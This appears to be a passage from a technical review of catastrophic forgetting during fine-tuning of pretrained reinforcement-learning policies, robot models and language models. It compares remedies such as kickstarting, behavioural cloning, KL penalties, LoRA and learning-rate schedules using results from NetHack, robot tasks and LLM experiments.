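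NetHack, a game of exploration and combat in randomly generated dungeons, provided a natural example of the imperfect cloning gap, where small mistakes keep a decent policy from getting far. The pretrained policy had learned from 115 billion steps of play to imitate AutoAscend, a bot that follows hand-written rules. It averaged 5,218 points but rarely left the first level, while the bot went much deeper.

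Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned this policy with a version of PPO and tested each final policy over 1,000 games:

| Training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

The policy lost most of its abilities under plain fine-tuning, even though training clipped gradient norms and began with a warm-up that kept the policy frozen. Fine-tuning with kickstarting doubled the policy's original score. With EWC, the policy lost less but still ended up worse than before fine-tuning.

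Two other differences between the runs complicate the comparison. The runs that used a remedy had no entropy bonus, a reward for varied actions that can make a good policy more random. This may explain some of the gap between plain fine-tuning and the rest. The weight on the kickstarting loss also halved about every 35,000 training steps, while the weight on behavioural cloning stayed constant. Kickstarting may therefore have done better partly because its constraint on the policy weakened over time.

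The researchers also tested the policies on deeper levels that they seldom reached. They had AutoAscend play until it reached a chosen level, saved 200 such games and let each policy continue from there. On level 4, kickstarting and behavioural cloning consistently improved performance. Their results differed in Sokoban, a branch of the dungeon where the player pushes boxes onto targets. Solving these puzzles brings no immediate reward, but it unlocks useful equipment. With behavioural cloning, the policy kept practising the puzzles from stored games. Kickstarting was less effective at preserving the skill, because the policy almost never visited Sokoban during early fine-tuning.

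### Why kickstarting succeeds in one case and fails in another

Kickstarting trains the policy to act as it did before fine-tuning, in the states it visits now. This helped in NetHack because the old policy had learned from an expert that played the first level well. As the agent went deeper, kickstarting also applied to the new states it reached. In Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task, the old policy had never trained on the opening states, so its behaviour there was arbitrary. Kickstarting pulled the agent back towards that behaviour, and Wołczyk and colleagues report that the method failed completely.

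If a robot can climb stairs but falls on scree, kickstarting would penalise it for departing from the behaviour that makes it fall, and would not protect its stair-climbing until it reached stairs. Behavioural cloning on stored experience of stairs would protect that skill and leave the robot free to change how it walks on scree.

Luo and colleagues give this distinction a general form. Let $\bar D$ be the average divergence between the old and new policies per step, measured on the situations that the old policy meets in the old task. If an episode has H steps and its return can vary by at most B, then

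$$|J_{\text{old}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{old}}(\pi_\theta)| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

They prove this for models that generate text from images and questions. The same argument applies to a robot, because the physics of the old environment is the same under both policies and cancels out of the comparison. A small divergence in the quarry does not give this guarantee unless the quarry closely resembles the old terrains.

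For a 200-step task, the bound guarantees that the success rate falls by no more than 10 percentage points only if $\bar D$ stays below 0.0001. For a single motor command drawn from a normal distribution, that allows the mean to shift by only about 1.4% of the standard deviation. Many larger changes would be harmless, so the formula is more useful for deciding where to measure divergence than for setting a limit on it.

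Behavioural cloning for a policy with memory would have to store sequences of experience instead of single states. For a meta-learned policy, these sequences should include both the early, uncertain part of each task and the behaviour after the policy has adapted. Examples from only the end of each task would protect the adapted behaviour but not the process of adapting. This is an inference from how such policies work, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

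### What a retention loss costs

A retention loss preserves the old policy's faults along with its skills. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that if the pretrained policy is poor, their remedies for forgetting can keep fine-tuning from improving it. An operator may also struggle to decide which states to protect.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, measured this cost on simulated robot tasks. They pretrained policies on recorded data and then trained them further by trial and error, without access to the recordings. Like kickstarting, their penalty compares the old and new policies on newly visited states, though it measures the divergence in the opposite direction. For a penalty of weight β, the ideal new policy is

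$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi^*(a \mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Q is the estimated future reward. Suppose the old policy chooses the better of two actions only 1% of the time, and that action is worth 1 more than the other. At β = 1, the new policy still chooses it just 2.7% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so 99.6% of the time. The same strong penalty that protects a good habit makes it almost impossible to break a bad one.

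Training without the penalty caused large early drops in success. A constant penalty reduced these drops but could limit final performance, especially when the pretrained policy was mediocre. Cho and colleagues got the best combination of small early drops and high final performance by steadily reducing the penalty to zero. The penalty helped most when the pretrained policy started with a high success rate, while weak policies had little performance to lose.

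Their test measures negative adaptation, so it doesn't show whether the policy kept any skill that the new task didn't need. Reducing the penalty to zero makes sense if the robot will stay in the quarry, because the penalty is no longer needed there once the new skills are stable. But if the robot has to return to ice, this also removes the protection for its ability to walk on ice.

### Task difference is a poor predictor

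An operator may not be able to predict the damage from fine-tuning by measuring how different the new environment is. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* defines the distance between two environments as the distance between their best policies, or between the values those policies assign to actions. This distance can be zero for the two versions of Reacher, since one policy can be best in both. Fine-tuning still did severe damage there, and the distance can't be used to predict it because it doesn't depend on which states the agent stops visiting.

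In their robot task, Wołczyk and colleagues put copies of the two known stages before the originals and changed only the copies' observations, adding a constant to every number the arm received. A constant of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 and 10 erased the original skills completely. The arm was learning the same movements each time, so similar skills offer little protection against forgetting if the network receives different observations.

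Other studies disagree on how task similarity affects forgetting. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) trained classifiers on a series of tasks and found that forgetting rose with the amount of data and as the last task shared fewer classes with the first. But earlier supervised studies that Wołczyk and colleagues discuss found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. One explanation is that very different tasks may use separate parts of a large network.

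In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) trained agents to find short routes through one network of points and then through another. Over a hundred trials, forgetting varied widely, and the similarity between the two routing tasks had no statistically significant effect of its own. The agents stored a separate value for each action in each state, so they could forget only by overwriting those values. Neural networks can also forget through changes to shared weights, so the result is weak evidence about them. The evidence as a whole gives operators no reliable way to infer forgetting from task similarity, so the remaining option is to measure it.

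### Checking a fine-tuned policy

Four checks can show different kinds of loss. Researchers have applied three to fine-tuned reinforcement-learning policies. They have only proposed the fourth for such policies, although they have used versions of it on agents that adapt through memory.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Return on earlier tasks | It falls after fine-tuning | El Mabsout and colleagues; Wołczyk and colleagues; partly Manjavacas and colleagues |
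| Likelihood of the old policy's actions | The new policy finds them improbable | Wołczyk and colleagues |
| Change in hidden representations | The network responds differently to old inputs | Wołczyk and colleagues |
| Performance with memory erased | Memory no longer helps on earlier tasks | Not yet on fine-tuned policies |

**Return on earlier tasks** is the only check that measures performance itself. The tasks should include some that the operator never used to choose settings or decide when to stop fine-tuning. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) points out that testing only at the end of fine-tuning can miss a temporary collapse. That would matter for a robot that keeps working while it learns.

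Averages can also hide a severe loss. If a robot keeps its performance on nine of ten terrains but loses all of it on ice, its average falls by only a tenth. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) measured how training on each task affected each earlier one and found that a small share of these task pairs caused most of the forgetting. For language models, *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks gains and unrecovered losses separately, so that progress on one question cannot hide failure on another.

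**Likelihood of the old policy's actions** is measured on recordings of the pretrained policy. The tester feeds the recorded situations to the new policy and calculates the probability it assigns to the actions the old policy took. The recordings have to come from the old policy because, as *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* explains, a new policy may no longer visit the states where it has changed most, so recordings of the new policy would miss the change.

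Checking how much probability the fine-tuned policy gives to the right actions takes little compute and needs no access to the old environment, but it can miss a lost skill or suggest a loss when the policy can still do the task. In the study by Wołczyk and colleagues, a robot arm's policy still gave high probability to some of the right actions for pushing around the wall after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, although its success rate had already dropped to zero. Later in training, the policy relearned the skill by finding a different way to do the task, so the likelihoods never returned to their original values.

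**Change in hidden representations** shows which layers fine-tuning has altered. The test runs inputs from the old tasks through the network before and after fine-tuning and compares each layer's activity. Wołczyk and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, a score that is high when both networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. In the robot arm's policy, the early layers changed quickly at first, then moved back towards their old state when the arm returned to the known stages. The later layers changed more and did not recover. A low score doesn't prove that the policy has lost a skill, since a network can do the same task with different features.

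A more specific version of the experiment measures damage to the parts of a network that perform a known function. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) does this for a language model's attention heads, which move information between words. It uses this measure to study why some training methods cause less forgetting, even where the divergence between outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting. Applying this approach to a meta-learned policy would require knowing which circuit performs adaptation.

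**Performance with memory erased** is the only one of the four aimed specifically at in-context adaptation. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) used a related test on RL². The researchers reset one agent's hidden state between episodes but gave it the task's identity after the first episode. It performed and behaved like an ordinary agent, which suggests that the hidden state mainly carried information about the task. When Najar and colleagues switched off METTA's memory updates during testing, its performance on a maze task dropped sharply.

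To apply this to a fine-tuned robot, the tester would run the robot on old terrains before and after fine-tuning, both with its memory intact and with its memory erased at regular intervals. Suppose that before fine-tuning it succeeds 90% of the time with memory and 50% without. If the figures after fine-tuning are 60% and 50%, memory adds only 10 percentage points instead of 40, and the robot has lost much of its ability to adapt. If they are 70% and 30%, memory still adds 40 points, but the robot has lost general skill. Testing only in the quarry would not distinguish these cases, because a specialised robot no longer needs its memory there.

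Erasing memory can also rule out fine-tuning as the cause of a decline. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) describes an agent with fixed weights that got steadily worse at a maze it kept repeating, until it did worse than an agent with no memory. The decline disappeared when the researchers wiped its memory at every attempt. A robot that gets worse over a long shift may likewise have built up a misleading memory. A reset would fix that, but not damage to its weights.

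## Experiments with large pretrained models trained by reinforcement learning

Plain reinforcement learning erased many of the skills that smaller policies started with in NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge. Large language models and large robot models have often kept nearly all of their earlier skills under the same kind of training. It isn't clear which result to expect for a meta-learned policy.

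### A useful but imperfect comparison

After training on an enormous and varied collection of text, a large language model can often learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. This resembles the in-context adaptation of a policy like RL². Vision-language-action models use similar pretraining to control robots. According to *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), developers usually take a model trained on images and text from the internet and train it to imitate robot demonstrations. The resulting policy takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs movements.

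Most of these models were not meta-trained by reinforcement learning. A robot model also gets its task from a written instruction, so it doesn't have to work the task out by trial and error. Experiments on these models therefore show whether skills survive fine-tuning, but give little evidence about whether the ability to adapt from experience does.

### Less forgetting at the same gain

*RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers from an outside source. Three of its experiments trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights, to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or call software tools. Another trained OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion weights, to pick up a can in simulation. A successful attempt earned a reward of 1 and a failure 0, with no penalty for departing from the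 starting model. The language-model experiments used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average.

The researchers trained dozens of models under different settings for both methods. They then retested the language models on six benchmarks of general ability, including common-sense reasoning and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Among the models with the best trade-offs between new and earlier abilities, those trained by reinforcement learning improved on the new task with almost no loss of earlier abilities. Those trained with supervision improved only with substantial forgetting, even when the gains were small, as in mathematics. Because the comparison is between models with equal gains on the new task, the difference in forgetting can't be explained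 by reinforcement learning having learned less.

### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

The researchers also looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the average KL divergence between the starting policy $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned policy π on inputs x from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

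An operator can calculate this without any data from earlier tasks, which makes it attractive if the old environments are no longer available.

They tested the link between divergence and forgetting on a three-layer network small enough to train hundreds of times. The network had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits, where a label counted as correct if it and the digit were both even or both odd. They then trained it further on the digits alone. Across about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, a single curve relating divergence to forgetting fit both kinds of training and explained 96% of the variation. A similar curve explained 71% in the language models.

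The total change in the small network's weights explained only 34% of the variation in forgetting. Scaling each weight's change by that weight's importance to the old task, much as EWC does, raised this to 58%. Methods that only keep the weights close to their starting values therefore limit a quantity that is weakly related to forgetting.

The researchers also trained the network on labels chosen to give perfect accuracy at the smallest possible divergence. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In this small network, the advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised training with other labels therefore came from the answers it converged to.

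### Why a model's own samples keep it close

This kind of reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning it learns from attempts the current policy has just made. Suppose that when the starting network is shown an even digit, it chooses label 4 with probability 0.4, label 0 with probability 0.1, and an odd label otherwise. A supervised dataset might label every even digit 0. If the network learns this perfectly, its divergence from the starting network, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, is log(1/0.1), or 2.3.

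Reinforcement learning rewards only labels that the network tries, and the network tries label 4 four times as often as label 0. The nearest perfect policy keeps that ratio, choosing 4 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Its divergence is log 2, or 0.69. Ordinary gradient steps strengthen the more common answer faster, so the result may differ somewhat, but even a policy that always chose 4 would have a divergence of only 0.92.

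If the starting policy succeeds with probability p, the nearest policy that always succeeds has a divergence of −log p from it. This is 0.69 for a success rate of 50% but 6.9 for a rate of 0.1%, so learning from its own samples can't keep a policy close to where it started if it almost never succeeds at first. *RL's Razor* proves that policy-gradient learning reaches the nearest perfect policy, but only for single decisions with rewards of 0 or 1, and for a simpler family of policies than neural networks. The proof also uses the divergence with the new policy first, while the best predictor of forgetting has the starting policy first. In the small network, the divergence with the new policy first predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

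Two experiments support the explanation that on-policy samples, the model's own answers, matter. On the chemistry task, *RL's Razor* compares four training methods that differ in whether they use these answers and whether they penalise wrong ones. The two methods that used the model's own answers, one with penalties and one without, kept more of the model's earlier ability and diverged less.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. After supervised training on arithmetic puzzles, an 8-billion-weight Llama model gained 25.5 percentage points on the puzzles and lost an average of 36.4 on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 60.4 points and lost nothing on the other tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when the Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

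Chen and colleagues also varied how fresh the samples were. Supervised training on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, even though those answers follow the always-correct distribution closest to that model. On the arithmetic puzzles, a small Qwen model trained this way reached a divergence of 896, compared with 35 under GRPO. Repeated training on a fixed set of answers can evidently move a model much further from its starting point than the distribution those answers came from. Forgetting was mild or absent when the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

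The advantage also depends on whether the new behaviour can change separately from the old. Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves. When a policy consisted of a single curve, on-policy updates lost slightly more of the old behaviour than supervised updates did for the same gain (0.70 against 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1). When the policy had separate curves for old and new behaviour, on-policy updates left the old curve largely intact, while supervised updates lost 0.12. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that on-policy updates barely disturb old behaviour that is well separated from the new. However, the target in that proof explicitly includes the old behaviour, whereas the quarry's reward includes nothing about ice.

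On-policy learning can also cause forgetting. If the sampled answers to a question are all right or all wrong, their rewards are equal and GRPO learns nothing from them. The model then gets no training on that question, just as a robot gets none on stairs it never reaches. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* saved the successful answers from reinforcement-learning runs and used them for supervised training, in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons. For a Llama model learning to program, average success on each problem ended 12.4 points below its earlier peak with the original order and 4.3 points below it with the shuffled order.

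### Where the prediction breaks down

Later tests of the link between divergence and forgetting have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across their models, methods and tasks. One small Qwen model reached a divergence of 34.9 when it learned arithmetic puzzles with GRPO, but lost only 0.9 points on other tasks. When the same model trained on its own initial answers to general-knowledge questions, its divergence was 3.0 and it lost 14.0 points. Divergence may still rank runs on the same task by how much they forget, but a value from one task is a poor guide to forgetting on another.

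*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports measurements of divergence and forgetting in two language models that learned new facts. Greater divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting on another. Each correlation used only six data points, so this is weak evidence against the finding that forgetting increases with divergence.

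Luo and colleagues doubt that divergence on the new task is enough to bound forgetting, because their bound requires divergence on earlier tasks. They also suspect that pretraining had already covered many of the tasks behind the optimistic results, so they trained models on five recent, less familiar visual reasoning tasks, one after another. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO, a model with 4 billion weights had an average accuracy of 70.1% when tested on each task immediately after learning it, but 55.9% across the tasks at the end. Supervised training fell from 62.8% to 40.3%, so reinforcement learning still forgot less. Adding a KL penalty on the new task's data reduced learning and did not consistently raise final accuracy across three model sizes.

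Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, tested a situation closer to a single deployment environment. They took models that process images and text, trained them on one new subject, and then tested them on ten benchmarks. A model with 2 billion weights reached 99.8% on questions from medical books but lost 67% of its starting score on counting objects in pictures. Gains in other abilities kept the overall average nearly flat. Averages like those in *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* could hide such a loss, although Kumar and colleagues also found much less forgetting in models that handle only text.

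A KL penalty on the new subject's questions did not reliably prevent these losses, and in one case the model still lost 36% of a benchmark score. Kumar and colleagues had more success with a retention penalty that compares the old and new models on random strings of text. With this penalty, the worst drop across three subjects and three model sizes was 9.1%. Random text would not resemble a robot's experience, so a similar penalty would need to be tested separately on robots.

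### Robot models that learned one task after another

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained vision-language-action models on sequences of simulated tasks. In one sequence, an arm had to pick up a bowl from five places, such as a drawer or the top of a cookie box, and put it on a plate. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a model with 7 billion weights, on each task for 10,240 episodes with GRPO and never returned to earlier tasks.

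The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a trainable correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

B and A are narrow matrices whose product has rank at most 32 here, so it can change the original matrix in at most 32 independent directions.

Average success on the five bowl tasks rose from 56.9% to 81.2%. Success on each task fell by an average of 0.3 percentage points between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence. On the other two main benchmarks, it fell by 1.0 point and rose by 2.4 points. On all three benchmarks, the model also improved at similar tasks it had not trained on. Forgetting stayed below 2 points when the researchers changed the camera, the lighting, the robot's position or the order of tasks, and when they used two other robot models. With EWC, the model forgot about as little on the bowl tasks,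 but average success reached only 66.1% because EWC restricted new learning.

Hu and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time:

| Training on the bowl tasks | Success before | Success at the end | Loss after later tasks | Success on unpractised tasks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 56.9% | 81.2% | 0.3 points | 57.1% |
| Supervised learning instead | 56.9% | 29.9% | 78.7 points | 1.1% |
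| Small policy, 12 million weights | 66.8% | 13.1% | 11.4 points | 0.0% |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 56.9% | 7.3% | 40.9 points | 0.0% |

With supervised learning on 432 demonstrations, the model learned each new task but lost most of its success on the earlier ones. The small policy's loss of 11.4 points understates its decline because the measure starts after a task's own training, when the policy had already lost much of its initial ability. Its final success was 53.7 points lower than before training. Both the small policy and the large model without LoRA trained on their own samples, so on-policy learning did not prevent their forgetting.

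These tests cover only robot skills, most of them closely related. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) points out that training on robot demonstrations makes such models largely lose their vision and language abilities. A robot model can therefore keep its manipulation skills throughout a sequence of tasks when it has already lost much of its broader ability.

### What might explain the clash

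Model size is a plausible explanation, but no experiment here isolates its effect. In Hu and colleagues' study, the small policy also differed from the large one in design and pretraining. The researchers argue that random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a new task's updates should rarely affect old skills. But the typical cosine between random directions in d dimensions is about 1/√d, which is only 0.0003 for the small policy's 12 million weights. Random updates would hardly interfere with old skills in the small policy either, so an explanation based on size must depend on how real gradients differ from random ones.

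Hu and colleagues also estimated how strongly the new task's gradient acted on weights that mattered to pretraining, getting 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. The two numbers are hard to compare because each was scaled by that network's most sensitive weight. Making already large models larger has not solved the problem. *RL's Razor* finds the same trade-off for supervised training at 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, and Kumar and colleagues found severe losses under reinforcement learning at 2, 4 and 8 billion.

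The effect of **pretraining breadth** remains a conjecture, because none of these studies varied it while keeping the model's size and design fixed. Quantity alone is not enough, since the NetHack policy forgot severely despite an enormous amount of pretraining. But all of that pretraining came from one game, whereas a robot model was also trained on images and text from across the internet. A meta-learned walking policy falls between these cases, because it trains on many terrains but only one kind of activity.

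Hu and colleagues tested **low-rank updates** more directly by raising LoRA's maximum rank from 32 to 512. The resulting weight changes had an average effective rank of 303, close to the 325 of full training, but forgetting was only 0.6 points, compared with 40.9 for full training. Low rank therefore doesn't explain the protection. They think LoRA helps by spreading changes more evenly across layers, but its changes were also about a tenth as large in total, which could explain the result equally well. Both methods also used the same learning rate, which may have been too high for full training. Low-rank updates aren't always necessary either, because the weight changes measured for *RL's Razor* had full rank and its language models still forgot little under reinforcement learning.

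Forgetting should be less likely when the model can already partly solve the new task, because the nearest successful policy is then closer to the starting one. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which the model already had some success, but did not test how much this mattered. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when they moved the new target far enough from the starting policy.

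Kumar and colleagues used GRPO to train a three-layer network to tell even digits from odd ones, as *RL's Razor* did. The *RL's Razor* network had first learned a little about both digits and clothing, and it forgot clothing slowly. Kumar and colleagues pretrained theirs only on clothing, and its accuracy there fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. The experiments may also differ in other ways, so this informal comparison doesn't establish that earlier training on digits slowed the forgetting. None of twelve alternative optimisers and limits on weight movement kept the clothing accuracy of Kumar and colleagues' network above about 54%, but a retention loss on random inputs kept it at 86.4%.

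A head start doesn't guarantee retention, however, since the NetHack policy could already play moderately well and still lost most of its skill.

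## Experiments with learning rates and update schedules

The earliest evidence for lowering the learning rate during adaptation comes from MAML. Finn and colleagues meta-trained their policies with a single adaptation step at a rate of 0.1. When they tested the policies with several steps, they got better results by halving the rate to 0.05 after the first. On a simulated cheetah that had to run forward or backward, nearly all the improvement came from the first step. The average return rose from −51 before adaptation to 293 after one step, 313 after two and 316 after three.

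Sampling noise could explain why halving the learning rate helped. In the earlier example of a policy whose only weight is its running speed, one noisy step at a rate of 0.5 leaves the policy about 0.25 from the target. A second step at the same rate is just as noisy and leaves it no closer, while a second step at 0.25 reduces the error to about 0.18. This argument concerns only the new task. Finn and colleagues showed that a falling rate can improve adaptation, but they did not measure retention by retesting the adapted policies on other tasks.

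Tests that measure both are much newer. Most date from 2026 and use language models trained with supervised learning, so their results apply to a meta-learned policy only by analogy.

### Lower rates at equal performance

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four billion-parameter language models on conversations between people and an assistant. They used a range of constant learning rates after a short warm-up and tracked each model's score on six tests of general ability. Every model lost some of that ability at every rate. When they compared runs at the same fine-tuning loss, the models trained at higher rates had lost more.

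They also measured how far the models' internal features had moved. For a given layer, they calculated the average angle between the directions in which activity varied most before fine-tuning and those in which it varied most afterward. The angle is zero for identical models. Higher learning rates rotated the features further at any given fine-tuning loss. In the model they examined most closely, much of this difference appeared within the first steps, and it grew slowly after that, so the rate at the start of fine-tuning may matter more than the rate later on.

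One weakness is that Rofin and colleagues matched the runs on training loss. A slow run may need more passes through the same data to reach a given loss, and may memorise more of that data in the process. Runs with equal training loss may therefore perform differently on new conversations.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found the same effect in much smaller models. They trained networks with 6 million weights on English text to the same loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at different learning rates, again to a common loss. The models fine-tuned at lower rates were better at English afterward than those fine-tuned at higher rates.

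Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting only up to a point. Below that, the number of steps grew in inverse proportion to the rate, but forgetting did not decrease further. This matches theory, which predicts that training follows a continuous path when the steps are small. So if halving the rate doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same score, the rate is probably already low enough.

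Extra training steps are a bigger problem in reinforcement learning, because a robot can't reuse old episodes the way a language model can train repeatedly on the same Spanish text. If the robot needs two hours in the quarry at one learning rate, it might need twenty at a tenth of that rate, with ten times the wear on its joints.

Marek and colleagues avoided this problem with replay, which mixes data from the old task into the new training. With English and Spanish text in each batch, the models could train at a high rate and reach the target loss much sooner, without the severe forgetting that a high rate otherwise caused. In their other experiments, text generated by the model itself worked about as well as real old data. A walking policy can't generate its own replay data this way because it outputs motor commands, not terrains, so its operator would need stored experience or the original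 simulator.

Replay and low learning rates both fail when the network is too small for everything it has to do. Marek and colleagues trained one of their 6-million-weight models on 100 billion tokens, which left it little spare capacity. It couldn't model both languages well at once, so a strong penalty for forgetting English prevented it from learning Spanish. Many walking policies are no larger than that model. If every learning rate gives the same poor compromise, the network may lack capacity.

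### What a small rate leaves unlearned

Prashant and colleagues compared a small fixed learning rate with their loss-adaptive schedule, which takes smaller steps when the training loss is high. One task was to learn facts about 200 fictional authors. The table shows accuracy on questions about these fictional authors and the average change, in percentage points, on four tests of earlier abilities.

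| Training | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, earlier abilities | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Standard | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small fixed rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Low-rank updates (LoRA) | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| Loss-adaptive rate | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

The small fixed rate seems to prevent most of the forgetting, but Prashant and colleagues chose the largest rate that kept average forgetting below 2 points on validation data, so a low figure was guaranteed. The more informative result is Qwen's accuracy on the new facts, which rose 12.3 points at this rate, compared with 30.0 under standard training.

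A fair test of the small rate would continue training until the model reached 83.5% and then measure what it had lost, but Prashant and colleagues stopped all of these runs after at most five passes through the data. Another option would be to measure the loss in the standard run when it passed 65.8%. If that run had also lost only 1.5 points by then, the lower rate would have had no advantage over stopping sooner. The table doesn't show whether this was the case, which is why learning rates have to be compared at equal performance on the new task. Rofin and colleagues and Marek and colleagues made approximately this comparison, and both groups found a real but limited advantage for lower rates.

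The loss-adaptive schedule passes this test. Its accuracy on the new facts was within 0.2 points of standard training for Qwen and slightly higher for Llama, and both models kept far more of their earlier abilities. Across two models and three tasks (the author facts, chemistry questions and instructions in Galician), scores on earlier abilities fell by an average of 10.3 points with standard training and 0.7 with the schedule.

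These averages include some losses. With the schedule, Llama still dropped 4.2 points on a test of common-sense reasoning. Qwen dropped 2.6 points on a test of resistance to popular misconceptions, compared with 13.9 under standard training. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether its answers were right, but less so than under standard training.

Prashant and colleagues chose the standard runs, their baseline, only for accuracy on the new task. A somewhat lower fixed rate might have reached nearly the same accuracy with less forgetting, as the experiments at equal loss suggest. The comparison also doesn't show that the rate has to follow the loss. The adaptive rate rises during training, and a preset schedule that rose slowly might do just as well, particularly if most of the forgetting happens early. Such a schedule would also be easier to test on a meta-learned policy,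 because it wouldn't need a training loss that falls as learning succeeds.

### The pretrained policy also matters

Rofin and colleagues found that sharper models forget more, so a fine-tuning learning rate that is safe for one pretrained model can be harmful for another.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by reducing the curvature of the models' loss before fine-tuning. The curvature term in forgetting grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so halving the curvature protects the old task as much as shortening that distance by 29%.

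One method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), begins each pretraining step by moving the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. It then calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This favours regions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. In models with 60 million weights, fine-tuning on program code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining but by only 0.1 after SAM, at the same fine-tuning loss. Before fine-tuning, the models pretrained with SAM were no better than the others, and sometimes slightly worse.

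Watts and colleagues also reduced later forgetting with two simpler changes to pretraining, a higher peak learning rate and a shorter final period of falling rates. Marek and colleagues also found that higher peak rates helped. The shortest final period that Watts and colleagues tried, 5% of training, gave the best combination of performance on new and old tasks, although 20% gave the best model before fine-tuning. SAM roughly doubles the computation for each step, but using it only in a late extra stage of training for a model with a billion weights still cut forgetting after mathematics training by 31%.

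Someone who controls the meta-training of a walking policy could try all of this and keep several checkpoints to compare. The policy with the highest return across the training terrains may not be the one that forgets least during fine-tuning. No experiment here tests that on a meta-learned policy, and MAML may be a special case. Finn and colleagues describe MAML as making the losses of new tasks highly sensitive to the weights, so that a small change brings a large improvement. Such a policy can learn to walk in the quarry with a small change to its weights, but that change could also have a large effect on how it walks on ice. The language-model results don't establish which effect is stronger, because they concern sharpness, which is about the curvature of the loss, while sensitivity in Finn and colleagues' sense is about its slope.

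### Freezing the policy before fine-tuning

Many reinforcement-learning systems use a critic's estimates of future reward to improve the policy. If those estimates are wrong when fine-tuning begins, they can quickly ruin a good policy. Some schedules train only the critic for a while before updating the policy, which seems an obvious precaution.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, studied agents that first learned from recorded data and then practised the same task without that data. In several standard methods, the critics had learned to give low value estimates for unfamiliar actions. The agents took many such actions during practice, and the low estimates then spread to the states and actions that led to them. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of two of these methods fell to near zero and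 never recovered.

Zhou and colleagues' own method, Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning (WSRL), begins with 5,000 steps in which the pretrained policy collects data and neither the policy nor the critic trains. Both then train rapidly on that data and on new experience. Performance still dropped at the start of training, but it recovered much faster than with the alternatives. To test whether a longer delay would remove the drop, they froze the policy for 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the critic trained. In six environments, the drop came later, after they unfroze the policy. They explain that the policy still has to adjust to the revised critic and to states that were not in the recordings.

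The collected data seem to matter more than the delay. Without the initial 5,000 steps, WSRL did worse or varied much more between runs. Collecting the data with random actions instead of the pretrained policy gave almost no benefit. Collecting for only 1,000 steps sometimes led to instability or a lower final score, while 20,000 steps slowed learning on one kitchen task. On a peg-insertion task with a real robot arm, WSRL raised success from 13 to 20 out of 20 attempts in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of collecting the initial data.

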